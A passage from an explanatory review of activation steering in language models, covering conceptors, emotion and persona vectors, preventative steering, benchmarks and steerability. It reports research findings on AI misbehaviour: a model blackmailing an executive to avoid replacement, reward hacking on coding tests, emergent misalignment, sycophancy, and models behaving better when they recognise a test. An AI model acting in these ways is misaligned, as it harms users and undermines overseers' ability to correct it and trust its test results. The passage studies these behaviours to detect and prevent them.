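Here σ is the energy in that direction, which is the average squared extent of the states along it. With an aperture of 1, energies of 9, 1 and 0.1 give multipliers of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.09. With an aperture of 10, even the weakest direction gets 0.91, so the conceptor filters out very little.

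Conceptors can also be combined much like search terms:

- NOT *C* = *I* − *C*
- *A* AND *B* = (*A*⁻¹ + *B*⁻¹ − *I*)⁻¹

NOT turns a multiplier of 0.9 into 0.1. If two conceptors share their main directions, AND gives 0.82 for a direction where both multipliers are 0.9, but only about 0.10 where one is 0.9 and the other is 0.1, so it keeps what the two concepts have in common. Sentiment and political leaning had too little in common for AND to be useful, because their subspaces overlapped by only about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. AND gave informative results for abortion and LGBTQ rights, which overlapped by about 0.50.

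Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested conceptors on two Gemma models and a Qwen model, using 100 sentence pairs for each of three concepts. At layers where a concept took up several dimensions, conceptors steered at least as well as added vectors, and they produced degenerate outputs 13 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for added vectors. The average of all the multipliers also helped to choose a layer without training a probe at each one. On most test sets, this average was high at the layers where probes worked well, but it was uninformative on clinical depression data in two of the models, where probes hardly worked at any layer.

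It seems too strong to claim, as the paper does, that conceptors can achieve whatever adding a vector can. The paper bases this claim on the finding that, for sentiment in Gemma, conceptors contain at least 95 percent of the usual difference vector. But these conceptors combine both positive and negative states, and multiplying by *C* scales a state along each main direction without ever reversing it. A conceptor can therefore make a text more emotional, but unlike adding a vector, whose sign can be chosen, it has no built-in way to turn a gloomy text cheerful.

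### Emotion vectors in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used plain vector addition to steer Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model*. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" to "brooding", and had the model write short stories in which a character felt each one. They ran the stories through the model, averaged the hidden states for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions. To reduce noise, they projected out the directions along which hidden states varied most in emotionally neutral text.

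The vectors responded to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user mentioned taking Tylenol, and the researchers changed only the dose. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the model's activation along the "afraid" vector increased and its activation along the "calm" vector decreased.

To test whether the vectors influenced the model's choices, the researchers had it choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, ranging from appealing tasks to fraud. The model tended to choose activities that activated pleasant emotions. Adding a pleasant emotion's vector while the model read about an activity made it more likely to choose that activity, and adding an unpleasant emotion's vector made it less likely.

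In one test of misbehaviour, the model works as an email assistant and learns from the messages that a company executive is about to replace it and is having an affair. An early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22 percent of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72 percent, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it to zero. Anthropic says the released model rarely blackmails the executive.

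A second test used programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. The model could still pass by reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the tests instead of solving the problem. It did so in about 5 percent of runs with negative "desperate" steering and about 70 percent with positive steering. Some of the runs with reward hacking contained no emotional language.

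Steering more strongly towards an emotion did not always produce more of the same behaviour. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but strong steering made the model reveal the affair to the whole company instead of using it as leverage. Steering towards happy or loving states made the model more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher. Developers therefore can't rely on steering towards pleasant emotions to make a model behave better.

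Anthropic calls these representations "functional emotions" and doesn't claim that Claude feels them. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects even to this weaker term. It accepts that the representations influence the output, but finds no sign that they broadly reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, as emotions do in animals. It also points out that the neural signatures of human emotions vary, while Claude's representations are uniform. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs* focuses more on practical uses, and treats the experiments as a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention for language models.

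For control, what else the vectors contain matters more than whether "emotion" is the right word. Characters in stories about desperation probably do drastic things, so the "desperate" vector may encode some willingness to threaten and cheat as well as desperation itself.

### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, automated the search for such directions. A researcher supplies a trait's name and a short description, and software does the rest:

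1. A language model writes five pairs of system prompts, which ask for the trait or for its opposite. It also writes 40 questions likely to bring the trait out, and instructions for scoring it.
2. The model under study answers half of the questions under each kind of prompt.
3. A second language model scores the answers from 0 to 100, and the software drops those that didn't follow their prompt.
4. At every layer, the software takes the difference of means between the hidden states of the two kinds of answer.

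This produces one vector per layer, and the researchers steered with each to find the layer that worked best. They focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up) in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), later researchers applied the same procedure to the Big Five personality traits, with one vector for each end of each trait, and combined the vectors arithmetically.

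Persona vectors can also be used for monitoring. Chen, Arditi and colleagues projected the hidden state at the last token of the prompt onto a persona vector, before the model had written anything. Across system prompts that encouraged a trait to different degrees, this projection had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.83 with the trait's score in the answer. Most of that correlation came from differences between types of prompt, and it was weaker among prompts of the same type.

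Fine-tuning can unintentionally change a model's personality. The researchers trained models on data sets with various flaws, such as wrong medical advice or mistaken mathematics, and found that some became more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. The shift in a model's hidden states along a trait's vector correlated with the change in that trait, with coefficients of 0.76 to 0.97. The researchers could predict much of this change before training by comparing how far the training answers and the model's own answers extended along the vector.

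One remedy is to subtract the vector whenever the fine-tuned model generates text. This suppresses the trait, but a developer has to keep doing it, and it can damage the model's other abilities. Chen, Arditi and colleagues also tried adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards, which they call preventative steering.

### Steering during training

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, compared the two remedies on a useful task. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, with 20 phrasings of each. Accuracy on the new facts rose from about 6 to 93 percent, but the model also became more willing to make things up. They then used the hallucination vector to bring its hallucination score back to the original level of about 20 out of 100:

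| Treatment | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% |
| Vector subtracted when the model answers | 37% |
| Vector added during training | 79% |

Their explanation is that newly taught facts and inventions resemble each other because both lie outside what the model originally learned. Subtracting the vector after training suppresses both. Adding it during training seems to let the model learn the facts without becoming more likely to make things up. Preventative steering also preserved scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while subtraction lowered them.

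Those measurements didn't include safety. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked whether the method also changes how often a model complies with harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on data written to bring out hallucination, and added the hallucination vector at up to three times its original length. The table compares no steering with the strongest setting, using HarmBench, a set of harmful requests:

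| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded | Hallucination score after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. The models' high initial compliance rates came from the hallucination data used to fine-tune them. When fine-tuned on sycophancy data instead, the same three models complied with only 8, 20 and 48 percent of the requests. Tang and colleagues therefore suspect that the steering mostly counteracted damage that the hallucination data had done to refusal.

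Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and their direction differed between safety tests. On the larger Qwen model, success on HarmBench ended where it began, while compliance with unsafe prompts on XSTest rose from 42 to 59 percent. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points within any series of steering strengths, so checking MMLU alone would not have revealed these effects. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller changes are hard to trust.

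The two studies also differ on how well the method suppresses hallucination. Chen and Arditi brought hallucination back to its original level, while Tang and colleagues barely reduced it in Llama. Chen and Arditi steered every layer and trained on true facts, whereas Tang and colleagues steered one layer and trained on data full of hallucinations. Either difference could explain the gap.

### Why adding a trait can prevent a model from learning it

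Training changes a model only to the extent that its predictions differ from the data. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes the added vector as a constant dose of the trait, so training doesn't need to change the weights to produce the trait.

Suppose that evil training answers are easiest to predict when the hidden state extends 3 units along the "evil" direction. Write *x* for the amount that the model's own weights produce and *a* for the amount that the researcher adds, and let the loss be:

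loss = (*x* + *a* − 3)²

Training moves *x* until the sum is 3. Afterwards the researcher removes *a*, and only *x* remains:

| Amount added during training | What training does to *x*, starting from 0 | Left after removing the vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Raises it | 3 |
| 2 | Raises it less | 1 |
| 3 | Leaves it alone | 0 |
| 5 | Lowers it | −2 |

In the last row, the vector adds more evil than is needed to fit the data, so training lowers *x* to compensate. This would also reduce a trait the model already had. If *x* started at 3, adding 5 during training would still bring it to −2.

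Grant and colleagues measured this push in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while it trained on evil answers. They computed the cosine similarity between the "evil" vector and the direction in which training would move the hidden state. Without steering, the similarity was 0.0122, so training was making the state more evil. With the vector added at strength 2, it was −0.0214, so training pushed the other way. Both values are small, but the state could move in thousands of dimensions. After training, the steered model's own states lay less far along the vector than the original model's.

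Steering during training reduced the model's "evil" score from 91.7 out of 100 with ordinary training to 33.3 at steering strength 2 and 2.8 at strength 9. When Grant and colleagues continued training an already strongly evil model on evil data, steering left its score 61 points lower than training without steering.

A random vector of the same length left 98 percent of the evil trait in place, and a sycophancy vector left 95 percent. This is evidence against the explanation that the model simply learns to treat the vector as a cue for being evil, because any vector should then work.

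The researchers also tried altering the gradients used to update each layer during training, without adding any vector. They made the gradients' component along the "evil" direction always point away from evil. After one pass through the evil data, the model's evil score was 0.5 instead of 90.0. When they forced the component towards evil, the model scored 97.7 even after training on harmless data, although its answers became much less coherent.

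The push along one direction is part of the explanation, but the toy model leaves out a good deal that is still unexplained. According to its third row, setting the push to zero should protect the model. But when Grant and colleagues deleted the push along the "evil" direction during ordinary training, the model still reached a score of 89.6, so it evidently has other ways to learn the trait. Deleting the same component during preventative steering raised the score from 23.6 to 43.2, which weakened the protection but didn't eliminate it. For hallucination, the vector strongly reversed the push but lowered the score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

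The method can also stop a model from learning harmless habits, a drawback that the toy model can't show. Grant and colleagues wrote every evil training answer in capital letters, a harmless habit that the model ought to pick up. Ordinary training produced 99.4 percent capitals, while steering at strength 2 produced 50.8 percent. Settings strong enough to block nearly all of the evil also blocked the capitals.

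Inoculation prompting can have a similar effect. Developers put an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples and remove it after training. Grant and colleagues found that such prompts made the evil answers easier to predict, which fits the idea that the prompt explains the trait away. The steering vector did so only at low strengths, and at strength 2 it made the answers harder to predict, just as an added amount above 6 would raise the toy loss. The prompts also protected Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct far better than steering did, with an "evil" score of 0.9 compared with 55.8.

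### Persona features in emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. The training data contained no such views, so the researchers had no obvious explanation for why training on insecure code led to these answers.

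In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning on insecure code or on bad advice in areas such as health and car repair. They then steered with each of the features whose activation had grown most. One feature had the strongest influence on misalignment. In ordinary text it was most active on the words of morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature.

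Adding the concept's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations made them better behaved. This suggests that fine-tuning on bad code strengthened a character the model could already write, because bad code is something such a character would produce. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

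If a model already has a direction for the wrong kind of character, a developer can try to keep fine-tuning away from it. Casademunt and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2025, called concept ablation fine-tuning. The developer projects out the unwanted directions at every training step, so training can't rely on them to fit the data, and stops once the model is in use. Casademunt and colleagues reported that the method reduced misaligned answers about tenfold. A person or another model still has to read the texts that activate each candidate direction and decide which directions are unwanted.

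The ablation removes the concept from the states that the later layers read, and it also stops training from adjusting the earlier layers along the concept's direction. Follow-up experiments separated these two effects. Removing the concept from those states accounted for most of the benefit in one model but none of it in another, where preventing the adjustments to earlier layers accounted for most of it.

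Preventative steering also seems to work against emergent misalignment, though the evidence is limited. In *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, Samyani and colleagues (2026) trained one model on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions and another on examples of reward hacking. Adding an "evil" vector during training reduced the rate of misaligned answers to zero in both models, as did inoculation prompting. But the rates without either method were only 2.6 and 1.4 percent. The test also had only eight questions, and a commenter on the post pointed out that asking them many times doesn't make up for having so few.

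Their other experiments are more informative about the mechanism. The researchers trained a model on mathematics answers in Spanish, French and German. Adding the Spanish vector during training made the model learn less Spanish, and subtracting it made the model learn more, as the toy loss predicts. In that loss, if *a* = −2, training would have to raise *x* to 5. They also tested whether using the inoculation prompt after training would bring back the unwanted behaviour. In most settings, it did so less in models trained with steering than in models trained with the prompt.

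### Steering in a developer's own tests

Developers also use steering to check their test results. A model may behave well in a safety test because it recognises the test, in which case the result doesn't show how it would behave in real use. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reports that it looked for internal representations connected with recognising tests and suppressed them while the model went through scenarios designed to tempt it to misbehave. Misaligned behaviour became somewhat more common in some of these scenarios, so some of the model's good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test.

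This is a sensible use of steering because the developer only needs a believable answer about the model's behaviour, not fluent text for a customer. It still needs a control that subtracts random vectors of the same length, because subtracting any long vector can make a model behave oddly.

Steering may also get harder to use. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an informal set of experiments, tried to steer models of different sizes away from information they had learned, including a fact about planets. In larger models, a narrower range of steering strengths changed the answer without making the text incoherent. The author suspects that steering against a clear, known fact does more harm than steering against a vague inference such as "this might be a test". If so, suppressing test recognition would do more harm as models identify tests with greater confidence.

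## How well steering works and when it fails

Golden Gate Claude brought up the bridge in nearly every answer, so the steering succeeded at adding the concept. But a reply also has to address the request and be readable, and steering that adds more of a concept often makes replies less relevant and harder to read.

### Scoring a steered reply

Most recent tests of steering rate each reply as in the tests of MANCELLE, from 0 to 2 each for the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, used these ratings with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and combined them in a harmonic mean:

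overall = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0 too.

For example, suppose a developer adds a formality direction while a model explains how to get limescale out of a kettle:

| Strength | Reply | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Just boil some vinegar in it." | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
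| 1 | "I would recommend boiling a little vinegar in it." | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| 2 | "The undersigned hereby recommends vinegar the aforementioned kettle." | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| 3 | "Pursuant hereto, pursuant to the hereinafter." | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

Increasing the steering strength from 1 to 2 raises the concept score from 1 to 2 but lowers the overall score from 1.50 to 1.20. An ordinary mean would give the unsteered reply 1.33, even though the reply isn't formal at all.

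*From Stories to Features* (2026) reports the same pattern in real models. As steering strength increases, the concept score rises while relevance and fluency fall. Comparisons of methods therefore depend on how the researchers chose the strength. AxBench used half of its instructions to choose the strength and the other half to score the methods.

### What AxBench found

AxBench covers 500 concepts, which its designers took from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2. Each concept therefore came with a feature that supposedly represented it. For the prompting method, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept. These are the overall scores for the concepts from layer 20:

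| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | not tested |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to steer) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

In AxBench, prompting beat every method that edits hidden states, and the two most popular of those methods did very badly. Wehner and colleagues got the opposite result in their tally, but AxBench is the better guide because it ran all the methods under the same conditions.

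A method that detects a concept well may still steer poorly. The difference of means was among the best methods at detecting whether a text contained a concept, but its steering score was poor.

The comparison favours prompting in one way, because developers train chat models to follow instructions but not to respond to added vectors. This difference in training doesn't help someone who needs a working product, but it means a low steering score is weak evidence about whether the model represents the concept.

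### Better features and trained vectors

The first replies to AxBench argued that it had used the wrong autoencoder features. A feature can be active whenever a text mentions baseball and still do little to make the model write about baseball. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, scored each feature separately on how well it responds to a concept in the input and how well it produces that concept in the output. Most features did not score well on both.

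After the researchers removed features with low output scores, autoencoders did better at layer 31 than the other methods that edit hidden states, and at layer 20 they reached 90.7 percent of the best method's score. This improvement may not generalize well. *From Input to Output* (2026) tested the same filter on Gemma-2-2B against a newer one that also uses a language model's interpretation of each feature. The newer filter scored 30.5 percent higher than the older one but only 23.2 percent higher than no filter, which means the older filter scored about 6 percent lower than no filter. The unfiltered score was 0.140, so a 23 percent increase would still leave it below 0.2. Filters also raise the average partly by dropping concepts, which doesn't help a developer who needs one of them.

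In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled the features instead, using the tags that users had put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. A feature that was often active in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely in others got the label "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench.

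Prompting still did better overall than feature steering. But feature steering came close on the concept score, so most of the gap must come from the relevance and fluency scores. This fits Jørgensen and Hansen's description of feature steering as "controlled damage".

Their result shows that some features have the effects their labels describe. It doesn't show that a developer can find a good feature for a given concept, because the researchers started with the features and kept only those that matched a tag well. The judge is also imperfect. Jørgensen and Hansen found that it gave a concept score of 0 to several replies about the right topic or a closely related one.

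Another response was to train the intervention, as ReFT-r1 does. Among later methods, RePS learns from pairs of better and worse replies, and HyperSteer trains a second network to produce a vector from a written description. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a trained shift of the hidden states steered Gemma-2-2B nearly as well as LoRA across the 500 concepts. Some of these methods are no longer lightweight. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) uses a 97.6-million-parameter network to move the hidden states of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma in several small steps instead of a single addition.

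The broadest recent comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), used a test suite called SteerScope to evaluate 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two sizes of Gemma-2. Trained interventions generally offered a better trade-off between producing the concept and avoiding side effects than untrained ones. But no method that edits hidden states produced more of the concept than prompting without also causing more side effects.

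*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) found the same order in seven models for one style, writing with analogies. On the paper's scale, Gemma-2-9B scored 3.22 with a neutral prompt, 3.94 with steering and 4.54 with a prompt that asked for analogies. Steering achieved a little over half the improvement that prompting did, and about the same share in the 2-billion-parameter model.

Prompting is therefore the baseline that other methods need to outperform, at least for adding a concept to the model's reply when the user is cooperative. These benchmarks don't test whether the control still works when a user argues against it. In the tests by Castillo and colleagues, an attacker's text removed most of prompting's effect.

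### Inputs that move the wrong way

An average over many inputs can hide a steering vector's failures on some of them. Daniel Tan and colleagues drew attention to this in 2024, using multiple-choice questions with two answers, only one of which shows a behaviour such as sycophancy. They steered at several strengths, recorded the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other, and fitted a straight line to this difference as a function of steering strength. The slope is the steerability, the amount by which one extra unit of steering favours the behaviour.

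Suppose a steering vector has a slope of 1 on seven of ten questions and −0.5 on the other three. It works well on the seven but moves the model away from the intended behavior on the three. The average slope is 0.55, which could be mistaken for a moderate effect on all ten questions.

According to Braun's *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Tan and colleagues found that steering vectors often had inconsistent, negligible or reversed effects on individual inputs, and that some behaviours could not be steered at all. Changing the prompt could also make a vector less effective. Tan and colleagues tested older models, but later tests still show large differences between behaviours. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steered replies towards six levels of thinking from a scheme that teachers use. The method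 scored 1.399 for "evaluate" but less than 0.51 for "remember", which requires the model to stop elaborating.

### Agreement between the training examples

Recent work tries to predict from the training examples whether a steering vector will work. One useful measure is how closely the differences in hidden states between paired examples point in the same direction. Researchers calculate the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the average difference, which is the steering vector.

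Suppose three pairs give the differences (1, 0), (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6). Their average, (0.4, 0.2), has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the first two differences and −0.45 with the third. Adding the average therefore moves inputs like the third one away from the behaviour, which is one way a vector can have the opposite of its intended effect.

Braun tested steering on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. Steering was more reliable when agreement was closer.

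### Separation between the two groups

Even if the average difference points the right way, the two groups of examples may overlap. The discriminability index *d*′ measures this by projecting every training example onto the line through the two group averages:

*d*′ = distance between the averages ÷ typical spread within a group

Suppose the formal texts average 1 on this line and the informal ones −1, and both groups have bell-shaped distributions. If the standard deviation in each group is 0.5, *d*′ is 4 and only about 2 percent of formal texts fall on the informal side of the midpoint. If the standard deviation is 2, *d*′ is 1 and about 31 percent do. In the second case, a text's position on the line is a poor guide to whether it is formal, so there is less reason to expect that moving a state along the line will change the formality of the output.

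Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, used a similar measure that includes the spread in every dimension, not just along the line. With **μ** for the difference between the averages:

signal-to-noise ratio = ‖**μ**‖² ÷ total variance within the two groups

They tested it on 38 sets of multiple-choice questions and six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Its correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82 in each model. The overall correlation was still 0.74 after they controlled for differences between datasets, and again after they controlled for differences between layers.

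The vector's length might explain some of this correlation. A longer **μ** raises the ratio and also moves the hidden state further when added with the same multiplier. But the agreement between examples, which does not depend on length, predicted steerability almost as well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.82, so length is probably not the whole explanation.

To find out what the ratio measures, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial hidden states with a known true direction for the concept. The ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated vector matched the true direction, but only −0.33 with the number of other active features and practically none with how much the features overlapped. A high ratio therefore seems to indicate that averaging has recovered the true direction. However, the experiment assumes that a true direction exists, and the evidence from real models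 is only correlational.

### Choosing a layer

Separation can also help researchers choose a layer. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared the layers with the highest *d*′ to the best layer from a full search over 22 layers and five strengths. The full search takes 110 runs per behaviour, while testing only the layer with the highest *d*′ takes five and testing the top three takes 15.

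These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, as the share of 50 test questions on which the model chose the answer that shows the behaviour:

| Behaviour | No steering | Highest *d*′ | Best of top three | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring immediate rewards | 68% | 86% | 92% | 100% |
| Accepting correction | 86% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Making things up | 36% | 48% | 66% | 80% |
| Survival instinct | 46% | 78% | 78% | 78% |
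| Sycophancy | 86% | 82% | 82% | 88% |

Across three models, the top three layers gave a median of 97 percent of the improvement found by the full search. They did less well on hallucination, and for sycophancy in Llama, the chosen layer was slightly worse than no steering. However, with 50 questions, a difference of four points is two answers.

The layer choice also worked when the models wrote full replies, where the top three layers gave a median of 90 to 100 percent of the best improvement. Predicting success on a single input was much harder. In multiple-choice tests with a high *d*′, the position of an input's hidden state on the line predicted fairly well whether steering would succeed, but in free text it did so inconsistently. A developer can therefore use separation to choose a layer, but not to decide which replies to trust.

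### The cost of finding a good setting

Braun's explanation is that some behaviours have no adequate single direction. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) that a useful direction often exists but takes a lot of searching to find ("rank-1" means steering with one vector). The best layer and strength differ between concepts, so when a test fixes one layer for all of them, a good vector can score badly because the layer is wrong for that concept. This could partly explain AxBench's low score for the difference of means.

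Testing every combination of layer and strength takes a lot of computation because each trial requires generating replies and having another model judge them. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, so trying nine strengths at each layer gives 720 combinations. Robertson and colleagues limited each search to 50 trials and used an algorithm that concentrates on settings close to those that have already worked. Many settings worked well for some concepts, but for others a small change in layer or strength ruined the result.

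The search was then restricted to the 15 layers where the training differences agreed most closely just before the model began its reply. High agreement at that point suggests that the model already distinguishes the concept in the same way for most inputs. Across 20 concepts and three models, the restricted search needed an average of 8.2 trials, down from 13.7, to reach 95 percent of the best result found. The best result hardly changed on average, but it got noticeably worse in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, in one case by 10.8 points out of 100.

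Some concepts remained difficult even with a good search. Robertson and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call granularity:

granularity = agreement between examples for the same question ÷ agreement between all examples

Suppose formality has the direction (1, 0) in half of the questions and (0, 1) in the other half. Examples for the same question have a cosine similarity of 1, but the average over all pairs of examples is about 0.5, so granularity is about 2. The steering vector is (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the right direction for any question. Better contrasting prompts would not help, because the examples for each question already point in the same direction.

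For concepts with higher granularity, the best results were worse (a correlation of −0.46) and took more trials. With only 20 concepts, this is suggestive at best. It also supports Braun's explanation more than readers would gather from the paper's framing, since no single vector can always match a direction that changes with the question. Each explanation is probably right for some concepts, and a developer can tell them apart to some extent by searching more widely before giving up on a vector.

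### Side effects

Steering can make a model worse at tasks unrelated to the concept. One reason is that when the added vector is long, rescaling shrinks the rest of the state. If a developer adds a perpendicular vector of length 10 to a state of length 10, the new state has length 14.1. Rescaling it to length 10 shrinks everything in the original state, including whatever the model needs for arithmetic or grammar, to 71 percent of its size.

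SteerScope measures such losses by giving the model the same tests with and without steering. These include tests of language understanding, general knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, social bias and truthfulness. Side effects generally increased with the concept score as Yang, Jiang and colleagues raised the steering strength. One trained method increased Gemma-2-9B's concept score by 1.30 points out of 2 but caused an average loss of 0.12 on the normalised side-effect measures. An average can hide a large loss on one test, so developers should check the abilities their products depend on.

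The researchers also used vectors built from English examples to steer replies to instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The concept was often about as strong as in English, but relevance and fluency declined more. Checking only for the concept would therefore overstate how well the vectors transferred.

Steering can also change traits correlated with the target. For example, steering Claude with its happy and loving vectors made it more sycophantic. Bias tests can catch some of these changes, but nobody can test for every trait that might change. Steering towards an apparently harmless concept can weaken a model's safeguards, so developers should repeat their safety tests on the steered model.

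### States that no prompt produces

Researchers also use steering as evidence about how a model normally works. But a model that cheats when researchers add a "desperate" vector may not cheat whenever its situation makes it desperate. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) argue that the function from prompts to hidden states is not surjective, meaning that some hidden states can't be produced by any prompt, and that steering almost always leads to such states.

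A model with a two-word vocabulary and room for two words of input has six possible prompts. At any one layer, these prompts produce at most six hidden states at the last token, which can be pictured as dots on a plane. Adding a steering vector to one hidden state produces another only if the vector happens to equal the difference between them. Real models have vastly more possible prompts, but the number is still finite, while the space containing their hidden states is continuous.

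The proof has to deal with the fact that steering vectors aren't random, because researchers compute them from the model's own hidden states. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Take any two prompts. Write the squared distance between the steered state for one and the ordinary state for the other as a function of the model's weights.
2. This function is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. The same holds when the vector is a difference of means, since that is also a function of the weights.
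3. A real-analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero. If the weights start out random, the chance of landing in that set is zero.
4. The researchers construct weights for which the distance isn't zero, so the function isn't zero everywhere and an exact match has probability zero.

They also consider a vector deliberately chosen to make the states match at one token. The states then almost surely differ at the next token.

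The proof assumes that the model uses smooth activation functions, starts from random weights and trains for a finite number of steps. It relies on an earlier theorem that different prompts still give different states after ordinary training. It also treats the states as exact real numbers, although computers round them. The researchers exclude the coarser rounding that developers use to shrink models.

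The theorem's most important limitation is that it covers only exact matches. Adding 0.000001 to one entry of a hidden state would almost surely produce a state that no prompt reaches, but the model would behave as before. The theorem therefore can't establish that steered states are unusual in any way that matters. That depends on how far they are from ordinary states, which Mishra and colleagues leave for future work.

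The researchers used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its hidden states by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. It recovered the prompt from ordinary states in all three models tested, but with steered states it failed at the first token because no token came close to matching. When the researchers took the nearest token at each position anyway, they usually got back the original prompt, which produced the unsteered reply.

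This is decent evidence that the steered states were fairly far from any ordinary state the algorithm tried. But the models had at most about a billion parameters, and the algorithm considered only prompts of the original length. A longer prompt might produce a closer state, though the researchers' attempts with other kinds of prompt also failed.

A prompt may also change behaviour through an internal shift similar to steering's, without producing exactly the same hidden states. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) started with text that a search had optimised to make Gemma-2-2B write in German. The researchers added this text to the end of 30 prompts and averaged the resulting changes in the hidden states. Using this average as a steering vector, without the text, produced German for 67 percent of the prompts, and doubling the vector raised this to 80 percent. Text and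 steering can therefore work through much the same direction, at least for choosing a language.

A steering experiment gives useful causal evidence that the later layers respond to a direction. It doesn't show that any input would move the hidden state as far along that direction, or that the rest of the state would look the same if one did. Researchers who want to draw conclusions about normal behaviour can measure how far ordinary prompts move the state along the direction and keep the steering strength within that range. They can also look for the behaviour in unsteered replies where the state is already far along the direction, as Chen, Arditi and colleagues did when they compared persona readings with the traits in a model's answers. If the behaviour appears only at strengths that no known prompt comes near, steering has shown that the model can be made to produce it, but developers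 have little reason to expect it from users who can only enter prompts.

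## Whether the steered concept is the one people mean

If a direction meant to represent formality actually represents the style of business letters, the mismatch will show when the model is steered with it while writing a letter of condolence. A direction meant to represent truth is harder to check, because the people who label statements as true or false can only record what they believe.

### The diamond and the photograph

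In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show, but its owners also want it to tell them whether the diamond is actually there. They can train it to answer that question only on situations simple enough for a person watching the camera to be sure of the answer.

Suppose the model's hidden state has two entries. The first is 1 if the diamond is in the vault and −1 if it is gone. The second is 1 if a person watching the camera would believe the diamond is there, and −1 otherwise.

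| Situation | In the training data? | Hidden state | Truth | Evaluator's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is there and the camera works | Yes | (1, 1) | There | There |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | Yes | (−1, −1) | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera | No | (−1, 1) | Gone | There |
| The diamond is there, but the camera replays footage of an empty vault | No | (1, −1) | There | Gone |

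In the training data, the two entries always agree. The difference of means is (2, 2), which weights them equally, but a linear probe can use any pair of weights with a positive sum. A million more examples of the first two situations would not narrow the choice of weights.

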